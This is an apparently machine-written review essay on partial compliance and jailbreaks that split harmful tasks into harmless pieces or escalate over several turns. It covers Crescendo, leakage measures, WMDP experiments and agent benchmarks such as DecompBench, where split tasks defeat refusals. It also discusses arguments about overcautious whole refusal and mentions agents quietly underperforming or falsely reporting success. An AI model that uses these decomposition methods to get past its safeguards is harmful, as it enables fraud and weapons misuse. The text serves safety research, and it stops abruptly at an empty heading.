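# Partial Compliance as an Opening for Decomposition and Multi-Turn Jailbreaks

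## What is the case against helping with the harmless part?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write almost any text a user asks for. Their developers train them to withhold some of it, such as instructions for building weapons or messages for defrauding people. A mixed request contains a part the model may help with and a part it should not. Partial compliance means helping with the permissible part and declining the rest. Whole refusal means declining everything, including the part the model would have answered if the user had asked for it alone.

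One security argument for refusing the whole request, the foothold argument, is that partial compliance gives would-be jailbreakers a place to start. A jailbreak is an interaction that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to withhold. On this view, models should refuse the whole request even if that makes them less helpful to some people who meant no harm.

### Refusal training and mixed requests

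Researchers have mostly pursued safety in language models by training them to refuse unsafe requests (*ALTSTEER*, 2026). The developer shows the model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, which commonly includes a statement that the model will not help and a rationale (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026). Further training then rewards the model for refusing when it should. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a binary decision, in which the model should comply fully with a safe prompt and refuse an unsafe one. Applied strictly, this rule doesn't let the model help with only the acceptable half of a message, because the decision covers the whole message.

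Suppose a user asks, in one message, for help setting up a bulk-mail tool and for the text of an email that impersonates a bank. Setting up the tool is routine technical work, and shops, charities and sports clubs send bulk mail every day. Phishing, a fraud that tricks people into handing over passwords or money, usually relies on messages that impersonate a bank. A model can comply fully, comply partially by explaining the tool but declining to write the email, or refuse the whole request.

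*UpSafe°C* (2025) similarly sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and recommends evaluating partial refusals separately because they may still serve a benign reading of the prompt. Many studies use only two categories, which makes partial replies hard to count. The human raters in *Refuse without Refusal*, for instance, were told to label a reply a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. Whether a partial reply to the bank request counted as a refusal would depend on which half of the request the rater took to be the core.

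Mixed requests also differ from dual-use ones. Dual-use information serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so a dual-use request may have no separate harmful part to refuse, and the answer may become dangerous only at a certain level of detail. Much of the recent work on partial answers concerns dual-use questions. This includes work on safe-completion, a training method from Yuan and colleagues that rewards the most helpful reply within the safety policy. The bank request can be split into a harmful part and a harmless one, but the harmless part is also dual-use, since a fraudster needs a mail tool as much as a charity does.

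One of the instructions that *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives to models is to comply partially, by declining the unsafe part of a request and offering a safe alternative. A longer version adds that the model should refuse briefly if no safe version exists. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats some whole refusals as errors in its October 2025 version. In one example, a user wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme and asks for a list of its employees with their emails, home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. The approved reply declines to share the private data and helps with approaching the company. A bare apology counts as a violation, as does a reply that starts collecting the data. In another example, a user wants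 an advertisement for a roommate that excludes white people, and the model should write the advertisement without the exclusion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not yet fully match the spec, but the foothold argument still contradicts the published policy of a leading developer.

### The four claims in the foothold argument

The argument runs together four claims, and different evidence bears on each:

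1. Harmless answers can be combined into harmful help.
2. Having helped once, a model is likelier to help with the next, worse step.
3. A reply that says which parts are acceptable does the splitting for the attacker.
4. Someone who has revealed a harmful aim should get no help at all.

Harmless answers could add up to harm through a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into subtasks that each look harmless and combines the results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this formally. Let $h$ be a harmful intent and let $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ be a sequence of smaller requests. The sequence is a decomposition attack if the requests together accomplish the intent ($\bigcup_i q_i \models h$) but no single one does ($q_i \nvDash h$ for every $i$). *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which builds a benchmark of such attacks on AI agents (models that act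 through software tools), describes a harmful task as a neutral capability plus the particular values that turn it to a bad use. The split must leave no subtask with both. For example, sending ten thousand emails is a neutral capability, and the content and recipients determine whether it is a newsletter or a fraud.

A safety-trained model may answer every piece of such a task without malfunctioning. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker does not need to trick the model, because each subtask is benign. The paper also assumes that the attacker does not already know how to do the task and needs a strong model to supply the answer. This assumption matters for the foothold argument because getting the harmless part from the model adds little if the attacker could do it unaided or look it up in a manual.

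The bank request does not meet the formal definition because one of its two parts, the impersonating message, is harmful by itself. A partially compliant model withholds that message and provides only a working mail tool. To use the tool for harm, the user must get the message elsewhere or split the writing of it into requests that each look innocent. The combination claim therefore also requires that the attacker can replace what the model withheld. How often this is possible varies with the task, since a convincing bank email is much easier to replace than expert knowledge of a pathogen.

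The claim about the next, worse step relies on a different mechanism. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so a helpful early answer becomes part of the input for every later reply. Multi-turn escalation exploits this by moving a conversation gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich and Salem (2025) compare to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. In the bank request, the worry is that a model already helping with the mail tool will be more likely to help with the message than if the user had asked for it at the outset.

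The comparison may not carry over to partial compliance. Crescendo-style escalation starts with a question so innocuous that the model has nothing to decline. A partial reply to a mixed request leaves both some help and an explicit refusal in the history, and the refusal might push later replies towards caution just as the help pushes them towards compliance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also has a rule against this kind of drift, under which the assistant should not let lower-level content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Whether models follow that rule is an empirical question.

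Decomposition and escalation, which are often discussed together, require different things of the attacker. In decomposition, the attacker can send each subtask to a model in a separate conversation and assemble the answers afterwards, so the harmful whole never appears in any single exchange. (With an agent, the pieces may instead pass through a single session, and the agent's own actions bring about the harm.) Escalation needs the conversation's history, because the earlier replies make the last one likely, and it ends with the model itself producing the forbidden content. Russinovich and Salem accordingly report that Crescendo is not effective on systems that keep no conversational history. Deleting the history would stop escalation but not decomposition. The same partial answer could therefore serve as a component in decomposition or as an early step in escalation, and we can infer little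 about one attack from evidence about the other.

The complaint that a partial reply splits the request for the attacker is about the information the reply reveals, rather than the momentum it creates. To comply partially, a model has to decide which parts of the request to answer, and its reply shows what it decided. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a public summary of the work by Yuan and colleagues, includes a sample reply like this from GPT-5. Asked for the specifications of a circuit to set off fireworks from a distance, the model names the kinds of detail it will not provide and then lists what it can still do, such as drafting a checklist of questions for a supplier. This shows an honest hobbyist how to proceed, but it also tells someone with worse intentions what the model regards as safe to ask. A full refusal without reasons would have revealed less.

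How much a partial reply discloses is partly a choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's January 2026 description of the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models, allows Claude to keep its reasons to itself when it declines all or part of a task. It does not allow Claude to hide the fact that it is declining, or to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. A reply within those limits could set up the mail tool and say only that Claude will not write the message. The user could still see where the boundary lies from which half got an answer, but the reply would contain no advice on what else to request.

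The claim that someone with a harmful aim should get no help at all is about how to treat a person, so it could be right even if refusing prevented no harm. Developers already accept a version of it. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should politely disengage once a user expresses a clear intent to do harm, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information. The *Model Spec* justifies this on the grounds that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit behavior. In its example, a model should refuse a user who says he is building a spherical bomb and asks for its volume. Disowning the bomb and then supplying the formula for a sphere counts as a violation, although the same formula is the approved answer when a user asks for the volume of such a bomb without showing any intention of building one. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith write that if someone asks how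 to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Claude should withhold the instructions it would give anyone else. It may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says he was joking.

Compared with the Acme and roommate examples, these cases suggest that the decision depends on the purpose the harmless part would serve. Seeking a business partner or a roommate is a legitimate purpose with an unacceptable demand attached, and the model can drop the demand and help with the rest. The geometry in the bomb example has no purpose except the bomb. The bank request is harder to classify. If it is a plan for phishing, the model should refuse all of it, because the mail tool is there to deliver the fraud. But companies also send imitation phishing messages to train their own staff, and someone organizing such an exercise might write much the same request. Under the *Model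 Spec*, models should assume good intentions where intent is unclear, and never question users about their intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. This fourth claim also applies only to users who reveal their purpose, which a competent decomposition attacker takes care not to do.

### The opposing claim

One objection to this argument is that an attacker can ask for the harmless part alone. If a model refuses the entire bank request, the sender can open a new conversation, ask only about the mail tool, and get the same full, friendly answer a charity would. The attacker has only had to send one extra message. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* makes the point that benign subtasks require no trickery. This supports the objection as much as it supports the foothold argument, because a rule for mixed requests never applies if nobody sends one. Refusing the whole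 request also doesn't remove the opening for escalation, which can begin from an innocent question. An attacker could still find the line between acceptable and unacceptable parts by sending them separately and seeing which ones the model answers.

The burden then falls on people who were not trying to evade safeguards, since they are the ones likely to put everything they want into a single message. A refusal of the whole message may not even tell them which part caused the trouble. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because it can leave people without information they need and legitimate work undone. They say the weight given to a possible harm should depend partly on the counterfactual impact of the model's help, for instance whether the information is freely available. Instructions for a bulk-mail tool usually are available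 that way. They add that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse and need not act as if it were the last line of defense. OpenAI takes a comparable view of spamming and scamming. According to the *Model Spec*, these are difficult to address through the model's behavior because the harm lies in how people use the content after the model has generated it, and the company deals with them primarily at the level of the whole system.

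Askell and Carlsmith also suggest imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and choosing the best single policy for all of them. They recommend this partly for cases where users split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to fulfill even if most senders mean ill, because they could do little harm. For the bank request, this means weighing what the fraudsters among the thousand would gain from mail settings they could have requested separately against what everyone else would lose without them.

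## Can harmless answers add up to a harmful one?

The idea that an attacker can combine harmless answers into harmful help has a theory behind it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, started from the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on how they fit together. They wrote a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(\{e_1, \ldots, e_n\})$$

where the $e_i$ are permitted pieces and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A filter that checks one reply at a time sees neither the other pieces nor the structure. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with spotting a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in a story where several robots each perform a step that looks innocent and together they poison someone.

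The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, though. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with the alphabet. Any useful model will print single letters, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but a person who knows which letters to request in which order already has the text. Permitted pieces therefore help only someone who knows the structure but lacks the content. A phisher easily meets this condition, since it's well known that email fraud needs a message and a way to send it. A novice who wants to make a pathogen may not know what to ask. The 2023 paper also suggests that an attacker might learn the structure from the model itself. If so, a partial reply that explains how the withheld part connects to the rest reveals more than one that only does the permitted part.

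### Learning a forbidden answer from permitted ones

Two years later, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) made this idea measurable. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker by their goals. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, such as the text of a phishing email. Success is all or nothing, because a reply is either forbidden or not. Most jailbreaks fit this description, including multi-turn escalation like Crescendo. An output filter could in principle stop all of these attacks, since the forbidden text has to appear somewhere in the model's output.

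An inferential adversary tries to work out the answer to a forbidden question from permitted replies. Each reply can be harmless on its own, because the attacker does the last step of the reasoning. The attacker can also succeed partially, by becoming somewhat more confident of the answer without being certain. The paper argues that resistance to jailbreaks does not guarantee safety, since a model that never produces a forbidden output could still be very useful to this attacker.

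To measure the degree of success, Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. They define impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm alone is a standard quantity in information theory, but it depends only on the ratio between the two beliefs. An attacker who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 have both become nine times more confident, so they would both score 2.20 in natural logarithms. But the first is now nearly sure of the right answer, while the second will almost certainly get it wrong. Multiplying by the final belief gives 1.98 and 0.02, which reflects the difference in danger much better. Counting right and wrong answers would avoid this problem but would miss an attacker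 who grows more confident without changing their answer.

Suppose an attacker has no idea which of four options correctly answers a question. One permitted reply raises the attacker's confidence in the correct option to 0.40, and another raises it to 0.75.

| | Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Second reply | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

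The two steps add up to 0.66, so scoring the replies one by one understates the total by about a fifth. The step score weights the gain from the first reply by the attacker's belief at the time, 0.40, while the overall score weights the same gain by the final belief, 0.75. If the second reply had lowered the attacker's belief, the step scores would have overstated the total. These errors cancel on average for an attacker who updates consistently, which follows from a rule the paper proves for expected leakage.

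The provider undercounts leakage more seriously if it scores each reply as though the attacker had seen none of the others. Suppose the forbidden fact is whether two switches are in the same position. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the attacker at even odds, so either answer alone leaks nothing. Knowing both positions reveals the fact, and the leakage rises to 0.69. So answers that are completely harmless on their own can, in principle, add up to a forbidden one.

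### A test on flagged questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether real models leak in this way, using questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in language models. Glukhov and colleagues kept only the questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. The filters would have blocked an attacker who asked any of these questions directly.

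The researchers tried three small language models as the attacker: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Each could send up to six messages to a much larger "victim" model. Filters on the victim's inputs and outputs returned nothing whenever they detected a problem. The four victims were the ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, a Llama with additional refusal training, and a Llama that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

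The attacking model broke each flagged question into narrower ones, collected the replies and then answered the original. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the four options before and after it had the replies, so the score measured its gain over its unaided performance. They excluded questions on which it already gave one option a probability close to 1.

Splitting the questions raised the attackers' average belief in the correct answers. The gain was larger than with PAIR, a jailbreaking method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies, and splitting set off the filters less often. In one biology question, the attacker's belief in the right answer rose from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25. The attack also remained effective against the unlearned model, even though unlearning had cut its score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%. The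 attacker may have worked out the answers from ordinary background knowledge, which unlearning is supposed to preserve.

The size of these gains is harder to interpret than their direction. Starting from a belief of 0.25, leakage can rise as high as 1.39 but cannot fall below about −0.09, so replies that change the attacker's beliefs at random will produce a positive average. If half of its beliefs in the correct answers rose from 0.25 to 0.50 and the other half fell to zero, the average leakage would be 0.17, even though the average belief stayed at 0.25. The paper also counts the attacker's wrong answers that became right, but it doesn't subtract the right answers that became wrong. PAIR was scored the same way, so the finding that splitting beat PAIR is more reliable than any estimate of how much the attackers learned.

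Another worry is that splitting a question might itself help a model reason, whichever model answers the pieces. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (formerly *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), found evidence that splitting is not a general aid to reasoning. It made the final answer less accurate when the strong model was willing to answer the question directly. They also wrote 50 harder biology questions, which safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model that asked GPT-5 for the pieces got between 45% and 51% right. The weak model working alone is a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as guessing, so the improvement is still large.

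Some questions could not be split into subquestions. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that asked for a single number. The attacker's subquestion just repeated the original question, and no related facts would have let the attacker deduce the number. In cybersecurity, the attacker often asked about a piece of code without including it, so the victim couldn't answer. The claim that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one is strongest for conclusions that someone can infer from related knowledge, and weak for isolated facts.

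### From a quiz answer to a completed harm

Answering every WMDP question correctly would not be enough to make a weapon. Li and colleagues built the benchmark from knowledge that is a precursor to, related to or a component of something dangerous, and they removed sensitive material before publishing it. They warn that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. The leakage formula does not account for this. It also gives every question equal weight, so learning a minor detail can count as much as learning the one thing an attacker still needed to succeed.

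Multiple choice also makes the task easier than a real attack. The attacker starts with four candidate answers and the guarantee that one is correct, whereas a real attacker may have none. The options can also give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the biology questions, about 32%, correctly without seeing the question. Measuring gains instead of raw scores partly corrects for this, because an attacker that could guess the answer from the options would have assigned it a high probability from the start.

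It is also unclear how often a model would have refused these questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker using those models would have had no reason to split the questions up. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions it usually refused when asked openly. The instruction to reply with a letter seems to make the model settle on an option before a refusal can form. In the leakage experiment, separate filters did the blocking, so the results show that knowledge can get past filters in pieces, but not whether an attacker learns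 more from a model that partially complies than from one that refuses outright.

The experiment also compared the model's help only with the attacker's own memory, not with what the attacker could have found using a search engine. Brown and colleagues argue that internet searches and open models without safeguards are enough to solve most existing safety tests. If they are right, much of the leaked information may have been available elsewhere.

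Harmless answers can help a model do more than score better on multiple-choice tests. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a leading model's harmless chemistry answers closed about 40% of the gap between them on hazardous chemistry tasks, though training on harmful answers worked better. The tasks involved writing instructions, which is closer to real harm than answering multiple-choice questions, but someone would still have to carry the instructions out.

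A randomized trial suggests how hard that can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on the production of a virus. Half could use leading language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The companies' safety classifiers, which might have blocked risky answers, were switched off, so they did not cause the low completion rates.

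The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. Participants with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and in a pooled analysis they were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from about 0.74 to 2.62. Stronger models have also appeared since the trial took place in the summer of 2025. Laboratory work is also unusually demanding. A phishing email requires no manual dexterity or sterile equipment, so someone who has the pieces has much less left to do before causing harm.

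### What it would cost to limit leakage

A provider might try to limit how much forbidden knowledge leaks through permitted answers, which Glukhov and colleagues call information censorship. A mechanism between the model and the user may alter or withhold replies. It satisfies the definition if the attacker's expected leakage stays below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, whatever questions the attacker asks and whichever of a specified set of beliefs the attacker starts with. Only shifts in the attacker's beliefs towards forbidden answers count as leakage, so the guarantee still holds if the attacker becomes confident in a wrong answer.

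Even if each reply stays within a leakage limit, the replies together can exceed it. The paper proves that if each reply leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ replies leak at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for dependence between the replies. This term covers cases like the two switches, where answers that leak nothing separately leak everything when combined. Without such dependence, the bound grows in proportion to the number of questions.

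*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) shows that an attacker needs at least $\log(1/\delta)/I$ queries to reduce the chance of error to $\delta$, where $I$ is the information that leaks per query. For a 1% chance of error, that means at least 67 queries if each leaks a tenth of a bit, but only 7 if each leaks a whole bit. Reducing the leak per reply forces the attacker to ask more questions, which helps only if the provider can also limit how many they ask.

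As an example of a mechanism that meets the guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomized response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect the privacy of people who answer sensitive questions. With probability $t$ the user receives the model's real reply, and otherwise a safe one such as a blank. The provider sets

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest expected leakage from one reply}},\; 1\right)$$

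Suppose that a single reply could leak 0.8 and the provider will tolerate 0.2. Then $t$ is 0.25, and three out of four replies come back blank. An attacker who asks ten times has a 94% chance of getting the real reply at least once. To keep total leakage over ten questions within 0.2, assuming the replies don't depend on one another, the provider would have to allow only 0.02 per reply, and one reply in forty would get through.

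Honest users would get the same blanks. The paper shows that if a blank is useless to them, the model's usefulness falls to a fraction $t$ of what it was wherever the provider applies the mechanism. The provider could exempt plainly unrelated topics, but not the innocent-looking questions from which an attacker could assemble an answer. A rule that covered only mixed requests would miss those questions, so it would not meet the guarantee.

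Randomly blanking out replies is a crude defense, and a cleverer one might do less damage. The paper's main theorem limits how much less. Let $U$ be the information that an honest user can gain from a reply. For any mechanism that keeps leakage below $\varepsilon$,

$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf_q\,(H_q + P_q)$$

Here $q$ ranges over the forbidden questions. $H_q$ is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to $q$ would still be about the honest user's question, and $P_q$ is what an attacker learns from the reply about the permitted answers to $q$. The infimum selects the forbidden question that gives the tightest limit. The full theorem also ranges over the attacker's possible starting beliefs.

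Knowing how to make a nerve agent wouldn't help answer a question about pruning roses, so $H_q$ is large and the theorem imposes little restriction. But if a doctor treating poisoning needs the same fact that a poisoner needs, $H_q$ is zero. The doctor can then learn almost nothing beyond $\varepsilon$, unless the reply also conveys something about permitted answers. Rewording the reply doesn't remove this limit, because the fact is the same whoever receives it.

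The theorem applies only to providers who insist on a guarantee against every attacker in the specified set. It doesn't measure how much harm a leak would cause or show that preventing it would be worth the loss to the doctor. A provider might reasonably accept that loss to withhold the few facts that would bring someone much closer to making a chemical weapon, but would have little reason to accept it to withhold mail-server settings.

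## How often does splitting a harmful task succeed?

Tests on AI agents come closer to measuring completed harm than quiz questions do, because agents can carry out steps as well as explain them. The most direct of these tests is DecompBench, the benchmark from *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It gives agents the same harmful tasks whole and in pieces, then checks what they did.

### Harmful tasks in a simulated office

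DecompBench has 253 tasks, set in a simulated workplace with a code repository, a database, cloud storage and a chat system. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm: data theft, destruction of systems or data, tampering with audit records, harassment, unauthorized access, financial crime, social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access) and sabotage of code. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks. Most tasks require the agent to work across several services, and about one in nine also require it to interact with a simulated colleague.

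DecompBench builds harmful tasks from harmless parts, whereas earlier benchmarks tried to split existing harmful tasks, some of which have no harmless parts. It uses 101 manually written templates, each a graph in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so no single action completes the task. The steps come from a catalog of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. A language model then wrote each task up as a request that states only the final objective, and researchers checked the results by hand.

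An agent gets each task in two forms. In the whole version, it receives the full harmful request in one message. In the split version, another model, GPT-4o, first divides the request into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The agent receives them one at a time, and the researchers clear the conversation history after each one to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for every subtask. They don't reset the workplace, so changes from one subtask are still there for the next.

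An attack counts as a full success only if it passes every checkpoint for the task, such as a particular row appearing in a database. Fixed rules decide about three quarters of the checkpoints. A language model judges the rest, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 91% of a sample. A refusal means the agent explicitly declined the whole task or, in the split version, any subtask.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
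|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised these agents' full success rate from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. It refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, and splitting roughly doubled its success rate. Refusals fell for every agent in all eight categories of harm.

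The refusal rates for split tasks overstate the agents' caution, because an agent had about six chances to refuse each task. GPT-5.6-sol's refusal rate of 16.6% per task would be about 3% per subtask if its refusals were spread evenly.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 refused the most split tasks and completed fewer of them than any other agent except Qwen3-Coder-30B. Better safety training accounts for only part of the difference, since GPT-5.6-sol completed just 58% of the split tasks it did not refuse, compared with 72% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers read the records of the attempts and attributed this lower rate to overthinking. The scores can't rule out caution, though, because any failure without an explicit refusal counts as a failure of capability, even if the agent deliberately did less than it was asked without saying so.

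Most of the remaining failures seem to have been mistakes. Depending on the agent, between 67.9% and 97.2% of the split tasks that fell short of full success involved no refusal. The most common problem for four of the seven agents was misusing a service, for example by mistyping a database column's name. In one attempt, the agent misread a colleague's reply, carried the wrong value through every later step and reported success throughout.

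Many of these attacks failed late in the task. When GPT-5-mini failed, its first error came in the last third of the subtasks 57% of the time, and across all the split tasks it passed 87% of the checkpoints. A human attacker who noticed the failed step could retry it or do it by hand, so the full success rate may understate what a persistent person could achieve with the same agent.

### What the splitting contributed

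The researchers tested whether refusal rates were low because the agents ignored obvious warning signs in the subtasks. They showed all 1,522 subtasks to three guard models, which are classifiers that developers use to flag unsafe messages. The guard models saw each subtask without the others or the original task. They judged between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless, and each model agreed with a human on at least 94% of a sample of 150 subtasks.

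So the agents were mostly answering requests that do look innocent. But about 46 of the 1,522 subtasks (3%) looked harmful by themselves. If each belonged to a different task, 18% of the tasks would contain one. Some of the refusals in the split version may have been responses to these subtasks.

The other control tested whether an attacker needed a capable model. The researchers gave the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, a small, fairly weak model that had been modified to remove its refusals. It never refused, but it completed none of the 253 tasks and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints, so the help of the more capable agents mattered.

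This control is incomplete because the weak model never received the split tasks. The pieces are much simpler than the whole, so it might have completed some of them. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed almost a third of the split tasks, and an attacker can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse or monitor requests. An attacker could therefore have completed at least some of these tasks without getting past the safeguards on leading commercial models.

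Splitting a task removes the signs of harm, but it also gives the agent a plan, whereas the whole tasks state only an objective. In each of its three runs, GPT-5-mini attempted about 30 whole tasks without refusing but finished none of them. Part of the jump from 0% to 68.3% therefore probably came from making the work easier. The researchers could have measured that part by testing a capable model with its refusals removed on the whole tasks, but they did not.

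GPT-4o, a much older model than most of the agents, wrote the plan from only the harmful task and a description of the workplace, without seeing any of the agents' replies. This matters for the foothold argument because the attack did not start from a partial answer to a mixed request. GPT-4o was also told to hide the purpose of each piece, which a partial reply would not do for an attacker. The result is strong evidence that agents will carry out the harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task, but no evidence that attackers depend on partial replies to find those pieces.

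When given whole tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of them but still passed 13.7% of all the checkpoints. The nine or so tasks it didn't refuse are too few to explain this, so it must have passed some checkpoints on tasks it refused. It may have done part of the work before declining, or some of the conditions may already have been met in the workplace at the start. None of the tasks it refused ended in full success. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could continue from where the agent had stopped, which would be the most important test of the foothold argument.

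DecompBench's success rates could be too high or too low for any particular attacker. The agent already has access to the company's systems and the splitter knows what they contain, which fits a dishonest employee better than an outsider. The benchmark also has no security team to notice an unusual change to the payroll. But the splitter was automated and made its plan in advance, while a skilled person could adjust after each refusal and might succeed more often.

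The four largest agents had only one run each. With 253 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 on split tasks is smaller than that, so it may be due to chance. The refusal rate fell by more than 75 percentage points for each of the four, which is far too much to be explained by chance in a single run.

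### Why another benchmark found a smaller effect

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller increase with its MT-AgentRisk benchmark, which spreads each of 365 harmful tasks, most of them from earlier benchmarks, over two to seven messages in a single conversation. Splitting the tasks raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points across six agents, ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

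One reason for the difference is that agents refused far fewer of MT-AgentRisk's tasks when given them whole. DecompBench tested three of its agents on both benchmarks, so the comparison is fairly direct. GPT-5-mini refused 46.0% of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk and completed 32.6%. In DecompBench it refused 88.3% and completed none. When an agent already completes a third of the tasks whole, splitting them has fewer refusals left to overcome. DeepSeek-v3.2 is an extreme case. Its success rate over several messages was 88.6%, which implies that it had already completed about 80% of the tasks when it received them whole.

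The split tasks in MT-AgentRisk also seem to have looked more suspicious. GPT-5-mini still refused 24.4% of them, over four times its refusal rate in DecompBench, and its success rate reached only 48.5%. The pattern was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose success rate rose from 31.8% to 44.7%.

Only 30.4% of the attacks in MT-AgentRisk split the harmful task into pieces. The other 69.6% leave the task intact and put a layer of indirection in front of it. The average increase of 16 points therefore measures multi-message attacks in general. Splitting also had no consistent advantage over indirection. When Li and colleagues grouped the attacks by what each one manipulates, the two groups of split attacks succeeded 67.9% and 73.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% and 72.2% for the two groups of indirect attacks.

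The two benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can see earlier messages. In MT-AgentRisk it can, which gives it a chance to notice where the task is heading, but the length of the conversation may weaken its judgment. In a test on 70 tasks with Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Li and colleagues found that dividing a task over more messages raised the success rate. Adding messages unrelated to the attack also raised it, but by less. Some of the effect may therefore come from the length of the conversation rather than from hiding the harm. DecompBench avoids this complication by clearing the history.

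Like DecompBench, MT-AgentRisk used a language model to plan the attacks. Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which has its own safety training, wrote all of them, and Li and colleagues found that the open-weight Qwen3-Coder could also write them effectively. An attacker who doesn't know how to divide a task can evidently get a plan from a model other than the target.

The scoring rule can affect the reported success rate as much as the choice of attack. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent completes the task. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same benchmark with six smaller models but counts any attack in which the agent's final response is not a refusal. Under a similar rule, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 on the split tasks in DecompBench would be at least 85%, twice the reported figure. The rate for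 the weak Llama model would have been 100%, even though it completed no tasks. A high attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone checked that the harm took place.

### Splitting in reported attacks

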